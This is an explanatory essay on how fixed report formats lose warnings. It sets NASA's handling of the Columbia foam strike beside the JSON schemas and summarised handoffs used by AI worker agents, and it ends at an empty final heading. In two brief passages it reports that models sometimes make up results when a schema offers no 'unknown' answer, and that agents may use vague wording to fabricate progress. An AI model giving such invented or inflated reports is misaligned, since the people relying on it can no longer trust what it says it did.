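# How rigid report formats bury anomalies: the Columbia briefing slides and structured reports from AI agents

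## What a report format fixes in advance

A report format sets a report's parts, their order, its length and the answers it permits. Accident forms, laboratory result sheets, briefing slides and the data files that programs exchange all have formats. Designers normally choose a format before the events that the reports will describe, so they have to guess which facts will matter. Their guess is usually good enough, but it fails when something happens that they did not think of, which may be when somebody needs the report.

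The best-known case is the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003. Investigators concluded that briefing slides and successive summaries had hidden a decisive warning from managers. A newer case is reports from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Agents now often work in teams, and one agent usually learns what another found only by reading its report.

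An *anomaly* is an observation that does not fit expectations and may change the decision. A *caveat* is a stated limit on how far a reader can trust a conclusion, so it is useful only if it appears with that conclusion. A *blocker* is a condition that must be resolved before an action is allowed, so it has to be reported to whoever could take that action. Once someone investigates an anomaly, it may lead to a caveat or a blocker, or turn out not to matter.

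### The backup with missing rows

Suppose a company is about to move its customer database to new machines and then wipe the old ones. A technician first tests last night's backup by restoring it on a spare machine. The restore works, but the restored copy has 9% fewer rows than the database had the day before. A colleague may have deleted some old accounts, or the backup may have dropped records without an error message. If the backup dropped records, wiping the old machines will destroy the only copy of them.

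If the technician has to fill in a form with one line per test, giving only the test's name, pass or fail, and the minutes taken, there is no place for a row count. The technician must choose pass or fail even when the true answer is "it passed, but something is odd", and a single line leaves no room to explain. The order of the form also matters. If the designer adds a remarks box at the foot of the page, the technician can record the anomaly there, but a manager who reads only the pass/fail column will miss it.

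The anomaly can disappear at three points:

- The technician does not notice it. The form asks whether the restore worked, so nobody counts rows.
- The technician notices it but does not record it, because no box fits or because the remark seems out of place.
- The technician records it, but it does not travel onward with its importance intact. The manager's summary for the director reads "backup tests passed, minor remarks".

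The director can't tell these cases apart, because the news about the rows never reaches them in any of them, but the remedies have little in common. A remarks box won't help if the technician never counted, and telling technicians to look harder won't stop the next summary from dropping a remark. Anyone who wants to blame or clear a format first has to find out where the anomaly was lost, by comparing the working notes with the form and then the form with the summary.

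### A schema in five lines

Programs and AI agents commonly exchange structured data as JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation in which named fields hold values. A *schema* is a machine-readable report format, usually for JSON, that names each field and the values it may take. Here is one for the backup test:

```json
{"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false, "required": ["test", "result", "notes"], "properties": {
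  "test":   {"type": "string"},
  "result": {"enum": ["pass", "fail", "unknown"]},
  "notes":  {"type": "string"}
}}
```

And here is a report that satisfies it:

```json
{"test": "restore nightly backup", "result": "pass", "notes": "9% fewer rows than yesterday. Cause not found."}
```

The word `required` introduces the *required fields*, which a report must contain for the receiving program to accept it. All other fields are optional, and Anthropic says its own agents fill in the optional fields they can and omit the rest. The word `enum` sets up a *closed list*, so `result` can only be `pass`, `fail` or `unknown`. The value `unknown` is an *escape value*, a permitted answer meaning "unknown" or "insufficient evidence". Without it, a worker that could not finish the test would have to break the format or make up a result, and models sometimes make one up. The `notes` field is free text.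 Setting `"additionalProperties": false` forbids fields that are not in the schema, so a worker cannot add a `row_count`.

This schema is fairly generous, and the anomaly did get into the report, but it could still be lost. `required` only ensures that the field exists, so a report with `"notes": ""` is just as valid. The escape value doesn't help because it is meant for a worker that lacks information, and this one has an extra fact to report. A bigger problem is that the next program may never read `notes`, for example if it starts the migration whenever `result` equals `pass`. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so position on the page hardly matters here, but it does matter which fields the receiving program uses.

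Real closed lists have the same problem. Tuggle and Chan (2026), in *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, show how to have a team of agents fact-check a fictional company's investor update. A separate worker checks each of ten claims and returns `confirmed`, `contradicted` or `unverifiable`, quoting the source lines it relied on. In one claim, the company says it lost no customer data during a "brief" interruption in May. The source document confirms that no data was lost but puts the interruption at 5 hours 58 minutes. None of the three verdicts fits both parts of the claim. Tuggle and Chan count it as supported in their answer key, but accept that a stricter agent may object to "brief".

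Their instructions contain two further simplifications. Each numbered claim gets one verdict, even when it bundles two figures. When a second agent finds that a quoted line does not support a confirmed claim, the verdict changes to `contradicted`, although `unverifiable` was available. A claim that has lost its support then carries the same label as one that a source refutes. A program that sorts by verdict would treat the two alike, though a careful reader could tell them apart from the quoted evidence.

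### Constrained decoding

Software can hold a language model to a schema while the model is still writing. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. *Constrained decoding* removes the tokens that would break the schema and lets the model choose among the rest. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as a proportion, which in simplified notation is:

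p_constrained(token) ∝ p(token) × 1[token is valid under the schema]

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. The probabilities of the valid tokens are then scaled up proportionally so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model has reached the `result` field of the backup report and, without constraints, would write `partial` with probability 60%, `pass` with 30%, `unknown` with 6% and `fail` with 4%. (These numbers are invented, and each word is treated as a single token.) `partial` is not on the list of allowed answers, so its probability drops to zero. The other answers add up to 40%, and dividing each by 0.4 gives `pass` 75%, `unknown` 15% and `fail` 10%. The format guarantees only that each report is valid in form. Three in four will contain `pass`, although the unconstrained model would have written something else 70% of the time.

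### How worker agents report in current systems

In a team of agents, an *orchestrator* gives each *worker agent* one part of a task and acts on the workers' reports. A *handoff* is the text or data that one agent passes to the next in place of its full working record. For example, a worker may read forty files and send the orchestrator a few paragraphs.

Those paragraphs are free text by default in the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a worker in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, keeps its search results, logs and file contents in its own context (the text a model works from) and returns only a summary. Anthropic's developer guide, *Subagents in the SDK*, also says that only the worker's final message goes back. It warns that the orchestrator may summarise that message again when it answers the user, and advises developers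 who want the worker's exact words kept to say so in the prompt. An anomaly may therefore have to survive two rounds of shortening, and without such an instruction no rule sets what the second must keep.

OpenAI offers a similar arrangement, in beta, for its GPT-6.2 models and several earlier ones. Each message between agents has a fixed envelope giving the message type, task name and sender, followed by a free-text payload. A root agent then combines the workers' answers. Workers can start their own workers, with no fixed limit on depth, so a finding from the lowest level may be summarized several times before it reaches the root agent. One of OpenAI's code samples shows the user the root agent's text but sends the workers' text to the error stream, which a developer could check but an ordinary user would not.

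All three companies also let a developer impose a schema on the worker. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* lists structured output as an alternative to plain text. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental batch mode for Codex, its coding agent. The mode starts one worker per row of a spreadsheet file, and the example schema requires `path`, `risk`, `summary` and `follow_up`, all free-text strings. Google's *Simple agents with LlmAgent* marks `output_schema` as an optional setting in the company's Agent Development Kit. In the sample travel planner in Google's *Build collaborative agent teams*, the worker that books flights has an output schema and the worker that checks the weather has none.

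Claude Code's version is part of its "workflows", scripts that run dozens or hundreds of workers. If the script attaches a schema to a worker, the worker returns matching JSON instead of prose, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the reference page for the feature that Tuggle and Chan demonstrate. Claude Code also checks the finished output. Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents* describes the general procedure, in which the software validates the answer against the schema and prompts the agent again if the answer does not match. In a workflow, five failed attempts end the call with an error.

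Software varies in how strictly it enforces a schema. For example, a designer can set a minimum length for a field to prevent empty notes. The Python version of Google's kit enforces that minimum. The Java and Kotlin versions pass it to the model but do not check the response against it, so the note may still be too short. If a response fails the checks those versions do make, the kit logs an error but still stores the raw text, which is harder for a program to use but preserves whatever the worker wrote.

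The systems also differ in how they handle a missing report. Anthropic's sample workflow audits a set of files for missing login checks, one worker per file. If a worker hits an unrecoverable error, its place in the results holds an empty value, and the last line of the script deletes empty values. The final list is then one entry shorter, and nothing in it shows that a file's audit was never finished. In the Codex batch mode, by contrast, a worker that exits without reporting leaves an error on its row of the output. Anthropic's built-in research workflow also records such gaps. If its checking agents cannot check a claim, for instance because of an error, the report lists the claim as unverified.

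In some systems, workers report through files. In MechMath Agent Team, a mathematical research system built by Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), workers exchange only structured files. One worker might break a theorem into smaller lemmas and submit them as a file. The orchestrator does not inspect its contents. It wakes the next worker and passes it the file it needs. Because the orchestrator never summarises, it cannot weaken a warning, but it also will not react to one unless a separate check turns the warning into a status that the orchestrator reads. Claude Code's workflows discourage file reports. When a worker in Tuggle and Chan's runs tried to write its findings to a summary file, it received a system instruction to return them directly.

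It is unclear how common enforced schemas are. In a March note, Willison (2026) observes that coding agents now widely support the worker pattern, but this doesn't show how the workers report. Lee and colleagues call structured output the default interface between language models and software, but they give no count, and their statement also covers agents' requests to tools, which routinely follow schemas. The documentation shows only that all three companies offer enforced schemas for workers' reports and that developers have to ask for them.

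### Why anyone fixes the format

The most obvious reason to fix a report's format is that software has to read it. Anthropic points out that without a schema, developers get free-form text that they must parse themselves. Lee and colleagues add that downstream programs cannot recover from malformed output. A script that looks for a field called `result` stops if it can't find one, whereas a person can make sense of a report even when its sections are in the wrong order.

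Fixed formats also make reports comparable. If a hundred workers each fill in `risk`, somebody can in principle sort the results. In the Codex example, however, `risk` is free text, so one worker may write "high" and another "some concern around login". A closed list would fix that but create the same kind of boundary cases that troubled the fact-checkers. Cao and colleagues' orchestrator records each task's identifier, description, owner and status in a ledger, partly to stop agents from using vague language to fabricate progress.

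Report length also matters because the reader's attention is limited and a model's context is finite. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page on the concepts behind Codex's workers, uses the term "context pollution" for useful information that gets buried under exploration notes, test logs and command output. Tuggle and Chan write that a single agent checking ten claims accumulates every source document in its context and starts skimming by the seventh. They report no measurement behind that figure, but the worry is reasonable, and it gives short reports a safety argument, since an anomaly can be buried in a long report as well as left out of a short one.

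Short reports make the worker decide what the orchestrator can do without, often with little information. Unless the worker starts with a copy of the whole conversation, Anthropic's orchestrator passes it only written instructions. A worker that does not know yesterday's row count will not notice that today's is short, so the anomaly is lost before the worker can decide whether to record it. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found information being lost between orchestrator and worker in *AppSci-Bench*, which tested how well models build agents for business tasks. Their test software split each job between an orchestrator and a coding worker that saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost. The split hurt weaker models more and did not hurt the strongest at all.

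## How the foam-strike warning shrank on its way to Columbia's managers

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 for STS-107, a sixteen-day science flight. After 81.9 seconds, a piece of the foam that insulated the very cold propellants in the External Tank came off and struck the left wing. The Center for Public Integrity's *NASA’s failure to ensure safety in human space flight* (2008) compares the piece to a briefcase. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

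NASA learned of the strike the day after launch. Engineers analysed it, asked for pictures of the wing but did not get them, and reported their results eight days before the re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account. It reprints e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts, so readers can compare what each group knew with what it passed on.

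Four groups handled the warning. The Intercenter Photo Working Group studied the launch film. The Debris Assessment Team, made up of engineers from NASA and its contractors Boeing and United Space Alliance, estimated the damage. The Mission Evaluation Room gave managers engineering support, and its manager, Don McCormack, reported the engineers' findings to the Mission Management Team. That team, which Linda Ham chaired, made the decisions.

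### The labels that foam already had

NASA's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. It shed foam on most flights anyway, and the shuttles kept landing safely, with an average of 143 small craters in their heat-resistant tiles. Over two decades, engineers and managers came to treat foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights, rather than a "safety-of-flight" issue, meaning a threat to the crew or the vehicle.

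NASA refined this division with other labels. A problem was "in family" if NASA had met, analysed and understood it before, and "out of family" if it was new or outside the expected range. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not remove and chose to tolerate, whereas "no safety-of-flight issue" meant there was no threat at all. The Board found that managers had confused these last two labels. After a foam loss in 1992, one NASA office closed its file on the event as an "accepted risk", while another office labelled it "no safety-of-flight issue".

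The most consequential label was "In-Flight Anomaly", a formal status much narrower than an anomaly in the ordinary sense. If a problem had this status, a named part of NASA had to solve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, flight STS-112 lost a chunk of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches. It came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand where the shuttle joins the tank, and it gouged the insulation on one of the booster rockets. The photo group recommended In-Flight Anomaly status, which NASA had given to every earlier bipod loss it knew of. A meeting under the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, assigned an "action" instead. Somebody still had to find the cause, but the next launch did not have to wait, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

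That label kept the STS-112 foam loss out of two places where people might have seen it. Program rules required each pre-launch review to discuss unresolved In-Flight Anomalies but not unresolved actions, and the documents for Columbia's review do not discuss STS-112. NASA's problem-reporting database also included only foam strikes declared In-Flight Anomalies, which, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, masked the full extent of the trend. Bipod foam is known to have come off on six flights before Columbia's final flight. Two of those losses went unnoticed until the investigators had NASA re-examine its films, and the STS-112 loss was not declared an In-Flight Anomaly, so the database could have held three at most.

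The remaining reassurance came from the launch review after STS-112, and it was weak. The manager responsible for the tank argued there that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue and, falsely, that nothing about the bipod ramp had changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss from the same area at 99%, although the Board later counted bipod losses on about 10% of flights. Officials at the review insisted on the label "accepted risk" to record that the danger was not zero, but they changed no hardware. Ham, who had attended the review, reread the argument for flying during Columbia's flight and wrote to Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is".

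### What Crater could and could not predict

The photo group spotted the strike on 17 January. None of its cameras had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus and one showed only the top of the wing. United Space Alliance classed the strike as "out of family", meaning outside the expected range or past experience. Over the weekend, Boeing analysts estimated that the debris measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches and was travelling at about 500 miles per hour.

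To estimate the damage they used Crater, a formula for how deep a piece of debris digs into a tile. Its ancestor was a 1966 equation for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, which engineers adapted to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the foam, and V is the part of the foam's velocity at right angles to the surface. V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's hard coating, so slower pieces do not penetrate. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 was chosen to match experiments, so the formula can be trusted only within the range those experiments covered.

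The range was small. The test pieces had volumes of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 millilitres), and testers had fired them at single tiles, because nobody believed that anything bigger could hit the shuttle. The larger of Boeing's two estimates comes to 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the largest test piece. The Board later settled on 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. (A box in its report credits the 1,200 figure to the initial analysis, but the main text says that the team believed in 640 at the time, and the team's own briefing used 1,920.) The report's tables allow this comparison:

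| Quantity | Range behind Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Velocity (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The volume shows how far the case lay from any experiment, but it is not an input to the formula. An engineer who checked only the inputs would find three of the four within limits and the diameter three times too large, which seems only moderately outside them. A report that listed each input but not the volume would have been accurate and still understated the problem.

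The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece. Boeing had almost finished moving Crater work from California to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced California staff.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. If that was right, re-entry would expose the aluminium airframe to extreme heat, which might burn through it. The team discounted the prediction for two reasons. In the calibration tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the testers found, so engineers regarded it as "conservative". It also did not account for the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest.

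The second reason has some physics behind it, though nobody had tested whether that layer would stop a piece of this size. The first reason is weaker. Crater was known to exaggerate only for pieces of 3 cubic inches or less, and the team assumed that the error would run in the same direction for a piece hundreds of times larger. The investigators concluded, in the chapter copied by Spaceflight Now, that the team had no theoretical or experimental validation for this. The engineers had overruled an alarming result, and because the 640-fold gap undercut their main reason for doing so, any manager relying on their conclusion needed to see that caveat with it.

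### The test that a request for pictures had to pass

The engineers knew how uncertain they were, and they wanted photographs. Military telescopes or satellites might have been able to image the wing in orbit. Three requests went up within five days:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle program manager.
- On 21 January a United Space Alliance manager, Bob White, passed on his engineers' concern to Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration.
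- The same day the Debris Assessment Team had its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, write to his superiors in the engineering directorate. He asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help, and warned that without better images the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Ham then tried to find out who had a "requirement" for images. She asked several managers, who all said they had none, but never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request on the morning of 22 January, about 90 minutes after making it. Rocha's e-mail had gone through the engineering directorate instead of the mission's chain of command, and program managers regarded the images as something engineers would like to have, not as an operational need.

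A United Space Alliance manager told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team debated the point that afternoon and decided that the need was important but that they could not call it mandatory. To show that pictures were mandatory, the engineers had to show that the damage might be dangerous, which they could not do without the pictures. The only answers available were mandatory and not mandatory, but the engineers could not tell which was right without looking. The Board describes this as an inverted burden of proof, since a safe organisation would have asked for proof that the shuttle was unharmed.

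Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. On 23 January the team discussed adding a slide to its briefing to say that it still wanted images. Many members were in favour, but the team dropped the idea. After hearing that their request had been refused, the engineers themselves left their strongest statement about the limits of their analysis out of the briefing.

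Managers had reasons for refusing. Ham worried that turning the shuttle would interrupt the science work. Managers also thought that earlier images had been poor, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military could see. Ham said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage, but the Board sets out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

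### From forty minutes to three

At 7 a.m. on Friday 24 January, contractor staff presented the team's findings to McCormack in the Mission Evaluation Room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes, even after the team had cut it to fit the schedule. It covered five damage scenarios, with a sixth unfinished. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range of its data. Both points were on the slides, which later became notorious for their wording and layout.

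They concluded that the analysis, which was limited, did not show a safety-of-flight issue. Engineers who attended thought managers came away believing that the analysis had proved there was no such issue. An analysis that finds no problem is reassuring only to the extent that it could have detected one, and this one relied on a tool that had never been tested on anything like Columbia's foam.

An hour later McCormack reported to the Mission Management Team for about three minutes, without the charts. About 25 minutes before he spoke, Phil Engelauf, who ran the flight directors' office, had already mentioned to the managers that the crew had been sent a video of the strike and knew that there were "no concerns". In the e-mail to the crew, sent the night before, a flight director had called the strike "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it.

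According to the transcript, McCormack said that one case was still to run, that there could be significant tile damage and that the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He also said that there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this", and he named the size of the debris, the place where it hit and the angle. But he did not quantify the uncertainty, and everything he named was an input to the calculation. The larger doubt was whether the calculation itself could be trusted. McCormack introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool". Nobody in the transcript mentioned that the foam was hundreds of times bigger than the test pieces, or that Crater had predicted a hole right through the tile and the engineers had overruled that result.

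Through her questions, Ham then sorted what was left of the warning into the available categories. She asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, just a tile to replace. McCormack agreed, adding that the engineers did not see a safety-of-flight issue "yet". Ham repeated this without the "yet", saying that there was no safety-of-flight issue, no issue for this mission and nothing to do differently. When McCormack again raised the possibility of significant tile damage, she asked what he meant. He said that the shuttle could lose an entire tile, and that the damage might go down to the denser layers. She asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", and he said "Right."

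Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom the managers trusted, added that he saw no safety-of-flight issue. People listening by telephone could not hear him, so Ham told them that there was no burn-through and that it was more of a turnaround issue, like those on other flights. Nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis. The "bottom line" in the Mission Evaluation Room's 8:59 a.m. log entry was that there was no apparent safety-of-flight issue and a good chance of tile repairs. The debris strike does not appear in the official minutes of the meeting, which Ham signed.

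It is hard to say whether the figure of 640 would have changed the outcome. According to the investigators' closing summary, as Spaceflight Now reproduces it, the engineers should have given managers a quantified range of uncertainty, the tools for this were in routine use, and managers should have demanded it. A credible range might have been impossible to calculate so far outside the test data, but the engineers could at least have shown managers why by stating the ratio in one sentence.

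One correction did reach the managers. On 26 January Rocha complained that they had been left with the impression that all the work was finished, when the engineers had still been studying a possible hit near the landing-gear door. McCormack told Ham this at the next meeting, on 27 January. By then the engineers had finished that case, again using Crater, and had again found no safety-of-flight issue. The correction therefore addressed the mistaken impression but not the doubt about Crater, and it gave the managers another reassuring result. That morning an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed with the conclusion. They all did, though they knew that most of the structural engineers at the centre still wanted pictures.

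### The leading edge

This history is limited evidence about reporting, because the team's analysis and briefing dealt mainly with tiles, while the foam breached the wing's leading edge, which was made of panels of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. Managers who had heard everything about Crater and the 640-fold gap would have learned that the tile analysis was weak, but not much about the part that failed.

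The team used a separate formula, similar to Crater, for the panels. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing small cylinders of ice, each a little over 2 cubic inches, because they considered ice the only realistic threat. The formula predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario from a study of the debris's possible paths, it hit the leading edge at 21 degrees, so the formula predicted a hole. The analysts reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. They relied on judgement and a qualitative extrapolation, without new tests. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

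The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that the team never fully presented these assumptions to the Mission Evaluation Room or the Mission Management Team. McCormack told the managers only that the engineers saw no issue if the foam had hit the panels. A United Space Alliance manager had already described the panels as "extremely resilient" in an e-mail on 17 January, before anyone had analysed the strike. Schomburg's expertise was in tiles, and neither he nor the managers clearly distinguished the tiles from the panels.

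The warning about the leading edge was therefore weakened mostly during the analysis, when a prediction of penetration became a judgement that there would be none. A better briefing would have shown how weak the support for that judgement was, but it could not have supplied the missing test. The tile caveat still mattered indirectly, because it was a strong argument for taking pictures, and pictures of the wing might also have shown damage to the panels. For that to happen, a manager would have had to react to the number, the military would have had to get a usable image, and an analyst would have had to see the damage in it.

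### Rolled-up information and structural secrecy

The Board thought this shrinking was typical of large organisations. It wrote that the higher information travels in a hierarchy, the more it gets "rolled-up", abbreviated and simplified, and that weak signals may drop out of memos and presentations. People who repeat the same conclusion often enough may also stop seeing the problem. The report's main example is STS-112, where reviewers restated earlier assessments of foam loss instead of asking why the foam had come off. The briefings of 24 January also fit this description, and a chain of AI agents that summarise one another's summaries might too.

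In her 1996 book on Challenger, the shuttle NASA lost in 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a broader problem that she called "structural secrecy". She meant that the way an organisation divides its work, ranks its people and routes its information can keep knowledge from those who need it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes structural secrecy as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. It also says Vaughan wrote most of the investigators' chapter on the parallels between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

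Structural secrecy covers messages that are never sent to managers, as well as those that rolling-up shortens on the way. E-mails in which engineers at two NASA centres discussed their worries about Columbia did not reach the Mission Management Team. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist, ran simulated landings with two flat tyres. At first he and a colleague had ruled out using the simulator because the Mission Management Team had not formally asked for the work. They later planned the runs for after hours because astronauts were training there. Daugherty sent the favourable results to a wide group but the worst ones only to his own management and a few selected engineers. The Debris Assessment Team also had an unclear place in the organisation. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties after an out-of-family event, but the group never received that status and had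 little direct connection with the managers it was working for. The Board calls this missing connection the "single most compelling reason" for the poor communication.

Vaughan pairs structural secrecy with the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat departures from a requirement as normal. She told the investigators, in testimony reported by Spaceflight Now, that danger signals that look clear in hindsight had looked mixed, weak or routine to people at NASA before the Challenger accident. A few days after Columbia broke up, Dittemore held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as the probable cause. Vaughan quotes him as saying, "We were comfortable with it."

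That habit of mind matters because at least one warning reached the top in full, without being summarised or put on a slide. On 22 January, two days before the briefings, Ham asked by e-mail whether it was possible to say that foam's density meant it could never cause safety-of-flight damage. The reply from Austin, a senior colleague, began with "NO". He wrote that NASA's own reviews had never been able to rule out a catastrophe from debris, and he listed the carbon-carbon panels among the most critical areas. The Board concludes that the managers had identified the right question and admitted the danger, but that there was little follow-through.

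## What the slide's layout did to the caveat, and whether it mattered

The slide that later became notorious is the sixth of thirteen in Boeing's *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003). Its title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the test pieces' volume as 3 cubic inches. The slide therefore put the engineers' main reason for discounting Crater's prediction at the top and the caveat that undercut it at the bottom.

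Edward Tufte, in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, puts part of the blame on slide software. Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, posted his reading of the slide on his website in March 2003, and the Columbia investigators printed nearly all of it in their report that August. The design researcher Don Norman calls Tufte's accusation nonsense in *In Defense of PowerPoint* (2005). Tufte and Norman agree that the slide was bad but disagree about whether it did any harm.

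### Eleven lines on six levels

Tufte counts eleven simple sentences on six levels: the title, a very big bullet, dashes, diamonds, small bullets and a remark in brackets. The table paraphrases them in order and adds what a reader might conclude after stopping at each line.

| Level | The line, in plain words | Impression so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test data indicate conservatism for tile penetration | The real damage will be smaller than predicted |
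| 2 | Analysts reviewed the foam tests behind Crater and some data connected with flight STS-87 | The same |
| 3 | Crater predicted far too much penetration of the tile coating | The formula exaggerates |
| 4 | Whether foam gets in depends on its speed at right angles to the tile | A technical detail |
| 5 and 6 | That speed varies with the size of the piece (for example, 200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches) | Another technical detail |
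| 4 | Soft foam needs significant energy to break the hard coating | Foam will probably bounce off |
| 5 | Tests show that "it is possible" with enough mass and speed | A big piece might not |
| 4 | Once through the coating, foam can do significant damage | A big piece might be dangerous |
| 5 | Slightly more energy can then cause significant damage | The prediction could easily be wrong |
| 3 | The flight is significantly outside the test data | The tests may not apply |
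| 4 | The foam measures 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests | Nobody has tested anything like this |

The order of the lines hid the caveat more than their hierarchy did. A manager who skimmed only the top three levels would have seen that Crater overpredicted and that the flight was outside the test data, because both lines start with the same kind of dash. Only the figures are a level lower. But a manager who stopped reading halfway down the slide would have missed the caveat.

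Even a patient reader had to work out how the two points marked with dashes were related. In the first, Crater's predictions were too high in the tests. In the second, the tests do not cover this case, which removes most of the reassurance in the first. An engineer writing a paragraph would have needed to join them with "but", and might then have noticed that the point after the "but" contradicted the title. Tufte takes a similar point from a 1998 article on business planning by Shaw, Brown and Bromiley. They argue that a list can show sequence, priority or membership of a set, but leaves every other relationship unstated.

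The slide's wording made things worse. "Significant" and "significantly" appear five times, describing the error in Crater's predictions, the energy foam needs to break the coating, the damage it can do afterwards (twice) and the gap between the flight and the tests. The same vague word therefore covers both a 640-fold gap and damage that could kill the crew. The "it" in "it is possible" is also ambiguous. Judging by the line above, it seems to refer to breaking the coating, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board took it to mean damage to the tiles.

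The title also goes further than the evidence under it by changing "tile coating" to "tile". The tests showed that Crater overpredicted penetration of the *coating*, and on the previous slide the analysts noted that it predicted damage in tests that had produced none. These results suggest that small pieces of foam often bounce off, but they are much weaker evidence that a large piece, once through the coating, would make a shallower hole than Crater predicted.

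The title page of the Boeing slides is dated 23 January, but the footer of every later slide is dated 2/21/03, after Columbia broke up on 1 February. The Board's reproduction has the same footer date. *More internal emails show concern about launch impact* (Harwood, 2003) reports that NASA released the slides on 21 February, so the software probably stamped the footer with the date someone opened or printed the file. The date is no reason to suspect that anyone rewrote the slide after the accident.

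The surviving deck may still differ from what the engineers showed. It has results for four damage cases, but they presented five on the morning of 24 January. The Board's copy of the sixth slide also attributes some of the test data to STS-107, the flight then in progress, while Boeing's file attributes the same data to STS-87. Boeing's version is almost certainly right, because the company's analysts were studying tile damage from STS-87 that week.

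### Why the size of the foam mattered so much

The line about speed and size looks like an aside, but it explains how the 640-fold gap affected the calculation. Volume matters through V*, the speed needed to break the coating, which is lower for bigger pieces. The seventh slide lists the values:

| Volume (cubic inches) | V* (feet per second) | Label on the slide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 542 | test |
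| 0.33 | 375 | test |
| 1 | 267 | test |
| 3 | 208 | test |
| 1,920 | 33 | flight |

Foam that travels at 720 feet per second and hits the wing at 10 degrees has a speed of 720 × sin 10°, or about 125 feet per second, at right angles to the surface. That is below 208, the V* for the largest test piece, so with that value Crater would predict no penetration. With a V* of 33, it predicts a hole 3.37 inches deep, which is more than the thickness of the thickest tile listed in the deck, 3.1 inches. The analysts also tried doubling V* to 67, which gave a depth of 2.49 inches.

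The deck contains no derivation of the 33. The alarming prediction therefore depended on a value for pieces of a size that nobody had tested, and changing that value could move Crater's prediction anywhere from no hole to one right through the tile. The analysts had the beginnings of the quantified range of uncertainty that the investigators later wanted, but they left it in the rows of a spreadsheet, with only a general remark that a little more energy could greatly increase the damage.

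The same slide casts doubt on "conservatism". An earlier flight, STS-50, had lost a similar piece of foam and landed with a gouge half an inch deep in a tile. When the analysts applied Crater to that strike, it gave a depth of 0.53 inches. If the formula greatly exaggerated damage from large pieces, it should have given a much higher figure. However, the analysts had only estimated the conditions of the strike and may have chosen V* to fit it. By their figures, the foam on Columbia's final flight hit with about ten times as much energy as the STS-50 foam, counting only motion at right angles to the tile.

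The deck contained plenty of bad news outside the famous slide. The fifth slide's title includes the words "Significant Tile Damage", and the seventh's refers to possible damage. *Professional Issues Assessment 3* (Wadler, 2013), a university exercise based on a later version of Tufte's essay, describes Boeing's three reports on the strike, 28 slides in all, as giving "mixed readings" of the threat. That description is fairer to the engineers than a judgment based on one slide.

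### Tufte's case against slides

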